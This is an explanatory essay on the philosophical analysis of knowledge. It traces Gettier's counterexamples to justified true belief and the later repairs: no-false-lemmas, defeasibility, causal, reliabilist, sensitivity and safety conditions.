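# Counterexamples and the Search for a Definition of Knowledge

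## What is an analysis of knowledge, and what refutes one?

An analysis of knowledge is an attempt to say exactly what it takes for a person to know something. In the late twentieth century it was among the most active topics in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and belief. In the 1950s several philosophers held that a person knows something when they believe it, it is true, and they have good reason to believe it. Then, in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Edmund Gettier (1963) described two imaginary situations in which a man meets all three conditions but still does not know. Nearly all epistemologists agreed that he had refuted the definition. They have since proposed other definitions and counterexamples to them, and no definition has won general acceptance.

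An analysis of knowledge concerns propositional knowledge, which means knowing that something is the case. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician. Here she knows a proposition, something that is either true or false. The analysis doesn't cover knowing a person or a city, as when Susan knows Alyssa or Vancouver. It does cover knowing whether the shop is open, because knowing this means knowing whichever proposition answers the question.

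An analysis of knowledge has the form "S knows that P if and only if J", where S is a person, P is a proposition and J is a list of conditions. Each condition must be necessary, meaning that nobody who fails it knows that P. Together the conditions must be sufficient, meaning that anybody who meets them all knows that P.

An analysis of knowledge also has to match knowledge in every possible case, not just the cases that have occurred. Every president of the United States so far has been a man, but being a man is not part of what it is to be president, because a woman could win the election. Philosophers test analyses of knowledge in the same way, by imagining possible cases. An invented case can refute an analysis even if it is unlikely, as long as it is possible. An invented black swan, by contrast, is no evidence against the claim that all the swans in a certain park are white, because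 that claim covers only the swans that are there.

Philosophers disagree about what an analysis should do beyond giving the right answer in every possible case. Some want it to identify the parts that make up knowledge itself, as a chemist identifies the components of a sample. Others want it to describe the structure of the concept people have in mind when they use the word "knowledge". Many writers leave the question open, since on either view a correct analysis must at least get every case right.

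### Justified true belief

The definition that Gettier attacked, usually shortened to JTB, has three conditions. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes it; and
3. S is justified in believing it.

The truth condition is there because nobody can know what is false. Eighty-four is not a prime number, so nobody has known that it is, however sure they felt. People sometimes say they "knew" their team would lose when it came back and won, but most epistemologists treat this as exaggeration. A claim can meet this condition without being proved. If a coin lands heads and nobody ever looks at it, it is still true that it landed heads.

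Belief here means outright belief. A football supporter who thinks the home team will probably win, but admits that it may well not, does not believe in this sense that it will win. The analysis requires belief because a person who has not accepted something hardly seems to know it. Apparent exceptions often turn out not to be exceptions. For example, Walter comes home, sees that his house has burned down and says "I don't believe it", but he then telephones his insurance company, which suggests that he does believe it.

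Without the justification condition, a lucky guess would be knowledge. Suppose William flips a coin and becomes convinced, for no reason, that it will land tails, and it does. His belief was true, but he did not know. Plato gives a similar example in the *Theaetetus*, where a skilful speaker persuades a jury of something that happens to be true. A belief is justified if it has proper support, even if the person has never defended it. Most people, for example, are justified in believing that five and five make ten, though they have never tried to justify that belief and would not know where to start.

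### The ten coins and the Ford

Gettier quoted two other versions of the definition besides this one. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm's version requires accepting a proposition on adequate evidence, and the British philosopher A. J. Ayer's requires being sure and having the right to be sure. Gettier argued against the version with "justified" and added that the same cases, suitably adjusted, would defeat the other two.

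Before telling his stories, he stated two principles about justification. The first is that justification is fallible, meaning that a person can be justified, to the degree that knowledge requires, in believing something false. The second is that deduction preserves justification. If S is justified in believing P, P entails Q (so that Q cannot be false if P is true), and S deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, then S is justified in believing Q. The Blog of the APA's *The Inclusion Problem in Epistemology* (2016) calls this second principle "closure". Both are easy to accept, since evidence from the senses and from other people nearly always leaves some room for error, and careful deduction looks like the safest way to move from one reasonable belief to another.

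In the first story, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But the president was wrong, and Smith himself will get the job. Smith also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he doesn't know it. His conclusion is therefore a justified true belief, but Gettier thought it clear that Smith does not know it.

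Smith's case refutes JTB only if justification is fallible and closed under deduction. His belief about Jones is false, because Jones will not get the job, so if justification guaranteed truth, Smith would not be justified in holding it. From this false belief he deduces a true one about whoever gets the job, and closure carries his justification over to it. Without closure, he would be justified in believing the falsehood but not the truth he deduced from it.

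In the second story, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith has another friend, Brown, but has no idea where he is. He picks three place names at random (Boston, Barcelona and Brest-Litovsk) and for each one forms the proposition that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in that place. An "either/or" proposition is true if at least one half of it is true, so all three follow from Jones owning a Ford, and Smith accepts them on that ground. In fact, Jones no longer owns a Ford and is driving a rented car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

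Smith's belief about the Ford is false but still justified, because justification is fallible. By closure, his belief in each of the three propositions is justified too. The Barcelona proposition is true because Brown is in Barcelona, but Smith has no evidence about where Brown is.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* identifies two features that these cases share, fallible justification and luck. Smith has the bad luck to be misled by good evidence, and then the good luck that his belief is true anyway. Philosophers now use "Gettier case" for any story in which a justified belief is true by luck. One possible case of this kind is enough to refute JTB as an analysis, even though few real beliefs are like this and JTB may be nearly right as a description of most beliefs.

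### What carries the argument

John Turri's *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* reduces the argument against JTB to three lines. If JTB is true, then the person in the Gettier case knows. The person does not know. So JTB is not true. The first premise comes from the details of the story together with the two principles. The second comes from neither. It is a judgement about the case, which philosophers often call an intuition and I will call a verdict.

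In the job case, Gettier gave a reason for denying that Smith knows. Smith's conclusion is true because of the number of coins in his own pocket, but he does not know that number and based his belief on a count of someone else's coins. In the Ford case, Gettier described the coincidence and stated that Smith does not know. Almost everyone who reads the stories agrees with him, but a philosopher who insisted that Smith does know could accept every detail of both stories and keep the definition. Weatherson (2003) pressed this point in *What Good are Counterexamples?*. The cases refute JTB only if we have reason to trust the verdict that Smith does not know, and philosophers now dispute whether we do.

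The philosopher Timothy Williamson examined a more formal version of the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Its first premise is that someone could stand to a proposition as Smith does in Gettier's text. Its second is that, necessarily, anyone who does so has a justified true belief and lacks knowledge. It follows that someone could have a justified true belief and lack knowledge, which contradicts JTB. The verdict that such a person lacks knowledge is again part of a premise, here the second. Williamson found fault with this formulation, but any version of the argument needs that verdict.

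### Too broad and too narrow

Gettier's cases show that JTB is too broad, because a belief that is not knowledge can meet its conditions. They leave open whether each condition is necessary. An analysis is too narrow if a person can know something without meeting one of its conditions, and Colin Radford argued in 1966 that JTB is too narrow as well. In his example, Albert is taking a quiz on English history. He thinks he does not know when Queen Elizabeth died, and gives 1603 as what he takes to be a guess. The answer is right, and so are many of his other "guesses". Radford concluded that Albert had learned these dates and never forgotten them, so he knows that Elizabeth died in 1603, though he does not believe it.

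This counterexample is less widely accepted than Gettier's. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel found in 2013 that many ordinary speakers react to such cases as Radford did. Some philosophers reply that Albert does believe the date, tacitly, and others that he is too unsure to know it. Most epistemologists still take belief to be necessary for knowledge.

If an analysis is too broad, the obvious remedy is to add or tighten a condition, and if it is too narrow, to drop or loosen one. Fixing one fault can therefore create the other. Requiring justification that guarantees truth would keep Smith's beliefs from counting as knowledge, but it would also exclude most of what people ordinarily take themselves to know, since hardly anybody's evidence about cars, colleagues or the weather is that good.

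### Before 1963

Stories like Gettier's are much older than his paper. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who look for water on a hot day and see a mirage, but find water under a rock when they reach the spot. In the fourteenth century, the Italian philosopher Peter of Mantua imagined someone who sees Plato running, mistakes him for Socrates and therefore firmly believes that Socrates is running, which is true because Socrates is running in Rome.

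These authors were not all attacking the same definition. According to Hilpinen's *Sed ubi Socrates currit?* (2017), medieval philosophers raised such objections to the view that knowledge is firmly held true belief, a definition that does not mention justification. Not everyone reached Gettier's verdict. Das's *Gaṅgeśa on Epistemic Luck* (2021) discusses a case from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy in which a person mistakes mist on a hill for smoke, infers that there is fire there, and is right. Das argues that the fourteenth-century philosopher Gaṅgeśa counted this inference as an event of coming to know. The Indian notion covers conscious episodes of learning, not standing states of knowledge, so the comparison with Smith is inexact, but it does show that not every careful thinker has thought that being right by luck rules out knowing.

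The usual history is that JTB was the accepted view for centuries until Gettier overturned it. Turri, in *In Gettier's wake*, quotes a 2001 textbook on which virtually all philosophers concerned with knowledge took some version of it for granted from Descartes to the mid-twentieth century. Dutant (2015), in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*, accepts that Gettier refuted JTB but denies that it was the traditional view. On his account, Western philosophers before about 1950 held that a known belief must bear a mark that only true beliefs can have and that an attentive person can always recognise. Descartes's "clear and distinct" ideas are the best-known example. Smith's belief about the Ford has no such mark, so on this older view he plainly does not know, and the case poses no puzzle. But few beliefs seem to have the mark, which leads towards scepticism. To avoid that result,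 Ayer, Chisholm and the American philosopher Norman Malcolm allowed fallible justification to be enough, and only then could Gettier's cases serve as counterexamples.

Dutant offers this as a rough hypothesis, and other historians describe the earlier history differently. In *Justified True Belief*, Verhaegh (2025) surveyed nine English-language textbooks published between 1899 and 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. Many philosophers of the period held that knowing is not a kind of believing, and they read Plato as saying so too. Both historians place the rise of JTB in the 1940s and 1950s, and there is good evidence for that. Chisholm first presented his own version as something he "suggested", but by 1977 he was calling the analysis "traditional".

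Verhaegh traces the method of testing definitions against invented cases to the same years. In 1952 Malcolm, who taught at Cornell, asked readers to imagine a walker who says, correctly, that a nearby gorge will have water in it. We would say that he knew if his reason was that it had rained three days ago, but not if he had no particular reason. Malcolm concluded that knowledge requires a reason and, by a similar comparison, confidence. A. D. Woozley, an Oxford philosopher, replied in 1953 with the case of a nervous student who feels unsure of every answer in an examination but gets them all right. We would still say that the student knew the material. Gettier took his doctorate at Cornell in 1961, and in the preface to his dissertation he named Malcolm as the dominant influence on his development.

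## How did the first repairs fail?

Gettier did not propose a replacement for the definition he had refuted, but other philosophers began to do so within months. Most kept truth, belief and justification and looked for a fourth condition. Counterexamples showed that some of the conditions they proposed were too strong and excluded real knowledge, others were too weak and let in lucky beliefs, and some were both.

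### No reasoning through a falsehood

In December 1963, six months after Gettier's paper, Michael Clark pointed out that Smith's ground for the Barcelona proposition, that Jones owns a Ford, is false. Clark proposed that S knows that P only if all of S's grounds for P are true, as well as the grounds for those grounds, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler version, which requires that S's belief that P not be inferred from any falsehood. Philosophers call this the "no false lemmas" condition, a lemma being an intermediate step in a proof. Under this condition, Smith lacks knowledge in both of Gettier's cases, because he also infers his belief about the coins from a falsehood, that Jones will get the job.

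Clark's condition that all of a person's grounds be true is too strong. Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, repeats an example from Keith Lehrer in which Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford. His grounds are that Jones works there and owns one, and that Brown works there and owns one. He is right about Jones but wrong about Brown's car. Because one of his grounds is false, Clark's condition implies that he does not know that someone in the office owns a Ford, though he plainly does. The natural amendment is to require only that enough of the grounds be true. Goldman thought that someone who relies on 17 background assumptions could still have knowledge if one were false, provided the other 16 would support the belief well enough alone.

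Even with that amendment, the condition is too weak. Chisholm imagined someone who looks into a field and sees what seems to be a sheep. It is really a dog disguised as a sheep, but a real sheep is out of sight behind a hill, so the belief that there is a sheep in the field is true. In the encyclopedia's more recent version, James sits on a park bench and sees a robot dog that nobody could tell from a real one by sight. A real dog is a few feet away, hidden from him. James's belief that there is a dog in the field is justified and true, but he doesn't seem to know it any more than Smith knew about Barcelona. Yet James did not infer his belief from a falsehood. He just looked, and doesn't seem to have inferred it from anything.

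A defender of the condition can reply that James inferred his belief from the unspoken thought that the thing in front of him is a dog. That thought is false, so the condition would exclude his belief. But in other cases the reasoning is explicit and every premise is true. *Defeasibility and Gettierization* (de Almeida and Fett 2015) adapts one from Turri. Linus shows his teacher, Dr Lamb, the title to a Lamborghini, gives her a ride in it and parks it in his garage, and she concludes that he owns it. Linus is lying. He is looking after the car for a cousin who has the same name and date of birth. But the cousin has just died and left him the car in an unopened will, so Linus owns it without knowing it.

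Dr Lamb doesn't know that Linus owns the car, though her conclusion is true and she can reach it entirely from true beliefs about how he has behaved. Defenders of the condition that all of a person's grounds must be true might reply that she also silently assumes Linus is sincere. But if every silent assumption counts as a ground, hardly anyone's grounds are all true, and the condition is too strong again unless its defenders can explain which assumptions matter.

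### No defeaters

If somebody told Dr Lamb that Linus was lying, she would lose her reason for thinking that he owned the car. In 1969 Lehrer and Thomas Paxson built a definition on this idea, following a suggestion of Chisholm's. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"* (2013) goes through the definition step by step. It covers knowledge that rests on evidence. Lehrer and Paxson also allowed for "basic" knowledge, which rests on no other statement, but took no position on whether any exists.

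On their account, S knows that P on the basis of evidence if and only if P is true, S believes P, and some statement E completely justifies S in believing P without any other statement defeating that justification. Everything now depends on the word "defeats". In their initial version, a statement D defeats the justification if and only if:

1. D is true; and
2. E and D together do not completely justify S in believing P.

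In the Ford story, "Jones does not own a Ford" is such a statement, because if Smith added it to his evidence, he would no longer have a reason to accept any of his three propositions about Brown. In the other story, "Jones will not get the job" is such a statement. The clause also excludes the beliefs of James and Dr Lamb.

But the initial definition excludes far too much. Suppose a professor sees a student, Tom Grabit, steal a book from the library. Unknown to the professor, Tom's mother says that Tom was not there and that his twin brother John took the book. She is a pathological liar and there is no twin. The professor surely knows that Tom took the book, because he saw him do it. Yet it is true that Tom's mother said it was his twin, and if the professor added only that fact to his evidence, he would no longer be completely justified in believing that Tom took the book. So by the initial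 definition, he doesn't know who took it.

Hauptli quotes a similar example in which guests see two friends married by a priest they know well, while elsewhere a bishop who has lost his mind denounces the priest as a fraud. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, credits Gilbert Harman with showing that there is almost always some misleading truth of this kind, so that under the unrestricted clause people would seldom or never know anything.

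Lehrer and Paxson's explanation was that the professor's justification did not depend on anything about Mrs Grabit. He had no beliefs about what she had said, and no grounds for any. Smith's justification, by contrast, did depend on Jones's owning a Ford. They therefore added a clause to the definition of "defeats":

3. S is completely justified in believing that D is false.

Smith is completely justified in believing that Jones owns a Ford, so the statement that Jones does not own one still defeats his justification. The professor is not completely justified in believing that Mrs Grabit told no story about a twin, so the statement that she told one does not defeat his.

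This version lets irrelevant mistakes do damage, however. Suppose the professor has excellent but misleading evidence that he was born in Miami. Consider the statement "Mrs Grabit said that it was Tom's twin, and I was not born in Miami". It is true. The professor is completely justified in believing it false, because of what it says about Miami. And if he added it to his evidence, he would no longer be completely justified in blaming Tom, because of what it says about Mrs Grabit. It meets all three clauses, so a mistake about his birthplace would stop him knowing who stole the book. Lehrer and Paxson's last amendment blocks this:

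4. whenever a statement C follows logically from D, and E and C together do not completely justify S in believing P, S is completely justified in believing that C is false too.

The combined statement implies "Mrs Grabit said that it was Tom's twin", which is enough by itself to undermine the professor's evidence. Because he is not completely justified in thinking this false, the combined statement fails clause 4 and does not defeat his justification. In the final definition, knowledge by evidence is therefore true belief completely justified by some statement, where no other statement meets all four clauses.

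The phrase "completely justified" remains a problem. If it means justified to the highest possible degree, people are rarely or never completely justified. If it means something less, the definition is incomplete because it does not specify how much less.

Other philosophers kept the idea but distinguished misleading defeaters differently. On Peter Klein's version, which de Almeida and Fett defend, Mrs Grabit's story is misleading because it undermines the professor's justification only by supporting the falsehood that a twin took the book. The further truth that she is a liar restores that justification. By contrast, the fact that Jones does not own a Ford undermines Smith's belief without relying on any falsehood. De Almeida and Fett also answer objections from Richard Feldman, Richard Foley and Turri, who argued that the defeasibility theory, properly understood, counts standard Gettier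 cases as knowledge. Linda Zagzebski has also constructed a case against the theory.

### A causal link to the fact

In 1967, Goldman explained Smith's ignorance by the lack of a causal connection, rather than by falsehoods or missing evidence. Brown's being in Barcelona played no part in causing Smith to believe the Barcelona proposition. If Smith had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, he might have known. Goldman proposed that, for empirical matters, S knows that P if and only if the fact that P is causally connected in an "appropriate" way with S's believing P.

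Appropriate causal connections between a fact and S's belief include perception, memory, a chain of causes that S correctly reconstructs by well-supported inference, and any combination of these. Suppose a mountain erupted centuries ago, and S finds the lava and infers the eruption. S then knows that the mountain erupted. But suppose instead that someone cleared all the lava away, and a century later someone else, who had never heard of the eruption, put lava there to make it look as if there had been a volcano. S's inference is as reasonable as before and its conclusion is still true, but the eruption is no longer among the causes of S's belief, so S does not know that the mountain erupted.

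The requirement of correct reconstruction rules out knowledge in cases like this one. A reporter sees something happen and writes it up, but the printer inserts a "not" by mistake. A reader overlooks the "not" and so believes the truth. An unbroken causal chain connects the event to the reader's belief, but the reader is wrong about how it runs.

Goldman also had to allow for knowledge of the future. A future event cannot cause a present belief, so he allowed the fact and the belief to have a common cause. If a friend says on Sunday that he will go downtown on Monday, his intention causes both his trip and the listener's belief in it. But if the friend changes his mind and kidnappers then force him downtown at gunpoint, the listener's belief is true by coincidence.

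The theory also gives the usual results for the sheep and the robot dog, because the hidden animal has no effect on what the observer believes. It also drops the requirement that a knower be able to give evidence. Goldman knew that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809. He had presumably read it in an encyclopedia, and memory had preserved the belief after he forgot the source. Requiring people to give their evidence would exclude a great deal of knowledge like this.

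Goldman himself published the case that refuted the theory, in his 1976 paper, though *The maturation of the Gettier problem* (Hazlett, 2014) credits the example to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the country with his son, naming the things they pass, and he identifies one as a barn. His eyesight is excellent, the barn is in full view and there is little traffic to distract him. Most people would say he knows that it is a barn. But Henry has just entered a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at a real one. Goldman thought that most of us, on learning this, would take back the claim that Henry knows, although later surveys have found less agreement than he expected.

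Henry's belief has the right kind of cause, since the barn he sees produces it through ordinary perception. The no-false-lemmas condition doesn't rule the belief out either. Even if Henry silently reasons from "that thing is a barn", that thought is true, whereas James's thought about the robot was false.

Lehrer and Paxson's initial clause excludes Henry's belief, since learning about the barn fronts would undermine it. The amended definition excludes it only if Henry is completely justified in believing that there are no barn fronts around. Perhaps he is, even though he has never thought about it. But then the professor seems just as justified in believing that Mrs Grabit has not invented a twin.

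### Reliable belief formation

Another proposal replaced justification with reliability. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. In the simplest version of the resulting analysis, S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes P, and a reliable process produced that belief. Like the causal theory, this analysis does not require the knower to be able to give reasons for the belief.

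This simple version does little about Gettier's cases. Smith believed a company president about the president's own appointments, counted coins and made valid deductions. These are all reliable ways of forming beliefs, so his lucky beliefs still count as knowledge. In the barn case, the result depends on how one describes what Henry did. Henry's belief counts as knowledge if the process was recognising a familiar kind of object by sight in good conditions, which is highly reliable, but not if it was "recognising barns from the road in this district", which is very unreliable.

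Goldman's answer in 1976 was to require reliability in certain situations that did not occur as well as in the actual one. To know that something is so, a person must be able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. The barn fronts make it a relevant alternative that Henry is looking at a fake, and he could not have told the difference. Goldman's opening definition, for cases where S simply perceives that something is so, was that S knows that P if and only if:

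1. S believes P through perception, without inference;
2. P is true; and
3. there is no relevant alternative in which P is false and S would still believe P.

Besides the barns, this fits the case of Sam, who sees Judy in the street and correctly believes she is Judy. Judy has an identical twin, Trudy. If Sam would have mistaken Trudy for Judy, he doesn't know that he is seeing Judy.

Condition 3 gives the wrong result when Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes that it is a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and Oscar tends to mistake them for dogs, so there is a relevant alternative in which he would wrongly believe that he was seeing a dog. By condition 3 he does not know that the dachshund is a dog, which is absurd. Goldman therefore limited the condition to alternatives that would look the same to S in every respect that helps to produce the belief. Oscar recognises the dachshund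 by its long body and droopy ears, which a wolf does not have, so the possibility of a wolf no longer prevents him from knowing that he is seeing a dog. To make this precise, Goldman specified each situation by the object, a complete list of its own properties, its distance and orientation, and the viewing conditions.

Goldman then noticed that some alternatives involve no perceived object. For example, an electrode on the optic nerve might have given S the experience of seeing a tree when S was perceiving nothing. He was inclined to extend the condition to these alternatives, but he did not revise his analysis to include them.

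In Goldman's last case, Sam has never been able to tell the twins Judy and Trudy apart. One day he falls and hits his head, and from then on, without being aware of it, he takes a woman to be Judy only if she has a mole over her left eye. Judy happens to develop one that same day, so Sam can now tell the twins apart, but only by luck. Goldman doubted that Sam knows which twin he is seeing, so he added a fourth condition, that S's tendency to form the belief must have "an appropriate genesis". He called the condition very vague and admitted that it left the problem unresolved.

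The word "relevant" is also unclear. Goldman asked whether a fake barn would still be a relevant possibility if the only fakes were in Sweden, or if one had once stood there but none did now, and he left the question open. He was attracted to the view that the meaning of "know" does not determine one correct set of alternatives, and that what speakers have in mind affects which ones they consider. Someone who has just been discussing Descartes's evil demon may take that possibility seriously, and Goldman accepted that his theory did not rule out scepticism.

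### 225 items

Shope's *The Analysis of Knowing* (1983), which includes "Judy's Mole", was the first complete survey of this literature, and Hazlett still regards it as the definitive account of the period. Its chapters are organized by type of repair: additions to the standard analysis, then causal and reliability theories, then proposals to drop one of the original conditions. *The Analysis of Knowing [Book Review]* (1985), a notice in the *Review of Metaphysics*, calls the field a "cottage industry" and puts Shope's bibliography at 225 items for what it describes as the industry's first decade. It also remarks that the examples had become so numerous that Shope gave each one a number and a name. Shope ended the book with his own definition, which the reviewer thought an important advance, but it did not win general acceptance either.

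### Where the luck got in

Hazlett sorts Gettier cases into those where the person reasons from a false premise, those where something other than the fact causes the belief, and those where the person could easily have been wrong because of something unusual in the surroundings. The repairs failed roughly in that order. Clark's condition ruled out the cases with false premises but not the sheep in the field. Goldman's ruled out the sheep case but not the barn case. Each condition excluded the kind of luck found in the cases known at the time, and somebody then thought of a case with a different kind.

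Ruling out more counterexamples made the definitions longer and vaguer. Lehrer and Paxson needed "completely" justified, and Goldman needed "appropriate" causes and "relevant" alternatives. Nobody had a way of applying these words without first judging whether the person in the example had knowledge. To decide whether fake barn fronts in Sweden are relevant, a philosopher more or less has to ask whether Henry would still know he is seeing a barn, which is what the definition was meant to determine.

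The failed repairs still taught epistemologists something about knowledge. Lehrer's office case showed that a false belief among a person's grounds doesn't prevent knowledge if the other grounds are enough. The Grabit case showed that only some of the truths a person is unaware of can deprive them of knowledge, and that it is hard to specify which. On Goldman's causal theory, knowledge depends on the history of a belief, so someone can know a date long after forgetting where they learned it. And if Henry does not know that he is looking at a barn, then knowledge can depend on objects a person has never seen, and on what he would have believed if he had looked at one of them instead.

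## Did conditions about nearby possibilities and skill do better?

Goldman could not say exactly which unrealised possibilities bear on whether Henry knows that he is looking at a barn. From the 1970s, other philosophers tried to specify them using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A possible world is "near" the actual world if little would have to be different. For example, a world that differs only in that a bus ran two minutes late this morning is near, and one where life never began on Earth is far away.

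Philosophers use nearness to explain sentences about what would have happened. "If Anna had overslept, she would have missed her train" is true if she misses the train in the nearest possible worlds where she oversleeps. A world where she oversleeps and a helicopter takes her to the station is also possible, but it is too far away to make the sentence false. Nobody has an exact measure of this distance. In discussions of knowledge, the distance depends on the person, the belief, the time and the method used to form the belief, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*.

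### Nozick's four conditions

The best-known early theory of this kind comes from a 1981 book by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. According to Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint of the relevant chapter, a person knows that P when, and only when:

1. P is true;
2. the person believes it;
3. the person would not believe it if it were false; and
4. the person would believe it if it were true.

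Philosophers now call condition 3 "sensitivity". The list does not include justification. For Nozick, knowing something means having a belief that "tracks" the truth.

Smith's belief about the Ford and Barcelona fails condition 3. If Brown had been somewhere else, the proposition would have been false, but Smith would still have believed it because of his evidence about Jones's car. James's belief about the dog in the field fails too, since he would have seen the robot whether or not a real dog was nearby.

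Condition 3 also answers Goldman's question about fake barns in Sweden. On Nozick's account, an alternative is relevant if it would or might hold if P were false. If the thing in front of Henry were not a barn, it might well be a fake one when the district is full of fakes, but not when the only fakes are in another country. Gail Stine and Fred Dretske also defended theories of relevant alternatives. On such a theory, to know by sight that a phone is an iPhone 6S, a person must be able to tell it from an iPhone 7, but perhaps not from a demon's illusion. Nozick thought that if his test determined which alternatives were relevant, these theories were just a longer way of stating condition 3.

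Condition 4 can fail even when P is true and S believes it, because it also covers nearby worlds where P is true. Nozick imagined a man floating in a tank while scientists stimulate his brain and give him, among other beliefs, the belief that he is floating in a tank. The man meets condition 3, since he would not believe this if he were not in the tank. But the scientists could have given him some other belief instead, and then he would have been in the tank without believing it. So he fails condition 4, and Nozick concluded that he does not know that he is in the tank.

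Nozick revised both conditions in response to a further example. A grandmother sees her grandson and believes that he is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was well to spare her the worry, and she would believe them. Her belief therefore fails condition 3, although she can see how he is. Nozick's revised conditions consider only worlds where the person uses the same method. If the boy were ill and she looked at him, she would notice.

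Nozick did not explain what makes two methods the same, and Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* shows why this matters. Suppose the grandmother's method is looking at her grandson. If he were ill, he might be sitting with a book, and she would think he was just enjoying it, so her belief is insensitive again. Suppose instead that her method is watching him play outside. If he were ill, he might play lazily in the sandpit, and she would think he was tired. If her method is as specific as "watching him zip around", condition 3 concerns a world where he is ill but zips around anyway, and she would still think he was well. The more exactly we specify the method by what she saw, the less her evidence can differ in the case where he is ill.

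### Hands and demons

Sensitivity also has a strange consequence for scepticism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, George has hands and believes that he does. If he had lost them in an accident, he would not believe he had them, so he can know that he has hands. But if a demon had taken his hands and deceived him into thinking he had them, he would still believe that he was not a handless victim of a demon. That belief is therefore insensitive, so it is not knowledge. This means George knows that he has hands but does not know that he is not a handless victim of a demon. Keith DeRose called statements like this "abominable conjunctions".

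Nozick saw this consequence and welcomed it. Writing in Jerusalem, he held that he knew he was sitting on a chair there but did not know that he was not in a tank on Alpha Centauri. If he had not been on the chair, he would have been standing up or in a nearby town, and would not have believed he was on it. If he had been in the tank, he would still have believed he was not. So he denied that knowledge is closed under known entailment. Gettier had used the corresponding principle about justification. Nozick thought this denial explained why sceptics seem right about demons and tanks even though people know a great deal about chairs and hands.

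Few philosophers were willing to give up so much. Comesaña, in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, points out that on Nozick's definition a person may know "A and B" without knowing B. One example is "George has hands and is not the handless victim of a demon". If the statement were false, it would be because George had lost his hands in some ordinary way, and he would not believe it. So he may know the whole statement without knowing its second half.

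The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave a similar example about barns. Suppose that all the fake barns in Henry's district are green and all the real ones are red, and that Henry doesn't know the colours distinguish them. He looks at a real barn. If it were not a barn, it might be a green fake, and he would still believe that it was a barn. But he would not believe that it was a red barn. On Nozick's theory, Henry can therefore know that he is looking at a red barn without knowing that he is looking at a barn. Yet he seems no better placed to know one than the other.

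In other cases sensitivity excludes beliefs that are clearly knowledge. In an example that Comesaña adapts from Jonathan Vogel, someone in Tucson leaves a glass of iced water outside at noon in July and believes two hours later, without looking, that the ice has melted. If the ice had somehow not melted, he would still believe that it had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* retells another of Vogel's examples, in which a spectator at a golf tournament knows beforehand that the 72 players will not all make a hole-in-one on a very difficult hole. The spectator would still believe this even if they were all going to make one.

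Most epistemologists have given up sensitivity as a condition on knowledge, but some still defend versions of it. In *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, for example, Adams, Barker and Clarke (2017) apply the requirement to the person's reasons and, like Nozick, do not require the person to be able to justify the belief.

### Safe belief

In 1999 the philosopher Ernest Sosa proposed reversing the sensitivity condition, which is about what S would believe if P were false. His condition, called safety, is that S would not believe that P without P being true. In other words, if S believed that P, P would be true.

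Turning a statement round in this way makes no difference with a plain "if". "If it is a dog, it is an animal" amounts to the same as "if it is not an animal, it is not a dog". It can make a difference with "would", as the American philosopher David Lewis showed with an example. Boris stayed away from a party because Olga was there, and Olga would have gone whether or not he came. It is true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone, because he would then have gone.

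Sensitivity depends on what happens in the nearest world where a belief is false, however far away that is, while safety depends on whether the belief is true in the nearby worlds where the person holds it. There are no demons in George's world or in any world near it, so his belief that no demon is deceiving him is safe, although he has no special evidence about demons. George can therefore know both that he has hands and that he is not a demon's victim. On Lewis's theory, the actual world is the nearest one, so checking only the nearest world where S holds a belief would make every true belief safe. Sosa therefore required the belief to be true in all nearby worlds where S holds it. He later added that S must hold it on the same basis, for reasons like those that led Nozick to mention methods.

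Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, illustrates safety with the example of Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and believes a few minutes later that it is in the basement. His belief is insensitive, because he would still hold it if the bag had got stuck on the way. But if the chute is in good order, the bag could not easily have got stuck, so the belief is safe. If a snag in the chute very nearly caught the bag, the belief is unsafe, and it no longer seems right to say that Ernie knows. Our judgement about whether he knows changes with the safety of his belief, which is good evidence for the safety condition.

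Pritchard's lottery case shows that the nearness of a possibility is different from its probability. Lottie has a ticket for a fair lottery with very long odds. After the draw, but before hearing the result, she concludes from the odds that she has lost. She is right, but many philosophers deny that she knows it. If she read the result in a reliable newspaper, she would know, even though a misprint is more likely than her ticket winning. Pritchard argues that very little would have to change for Lottie's ticket to win, while more would have to change for a careful newspaper to print the wrong numbers.

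Defenders of safety disagree about how much error it permits. Sosa and Timothy Williamson allow no false belief in any nearby world. Pritchard's earlier formulations allow none in the nearest worlds and a few in worlds slightly further away. If safety required the belief to be true only in the great majority of nearby worlds, Lottie would know that she had lost.

Beliefs that could not be false under any circumstances need separate treatment. Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a calculator that, unknown to him, is broken and gives random answers. It happens to show the correct answer, 156. His belief is true in every possible world, so it could not easily have been false, but he does not know the answer. Pritchard solves this by considering every belief that Mathema might have formed in the same way, including beliefs in the wrong answers that the calculator could easily have shown.

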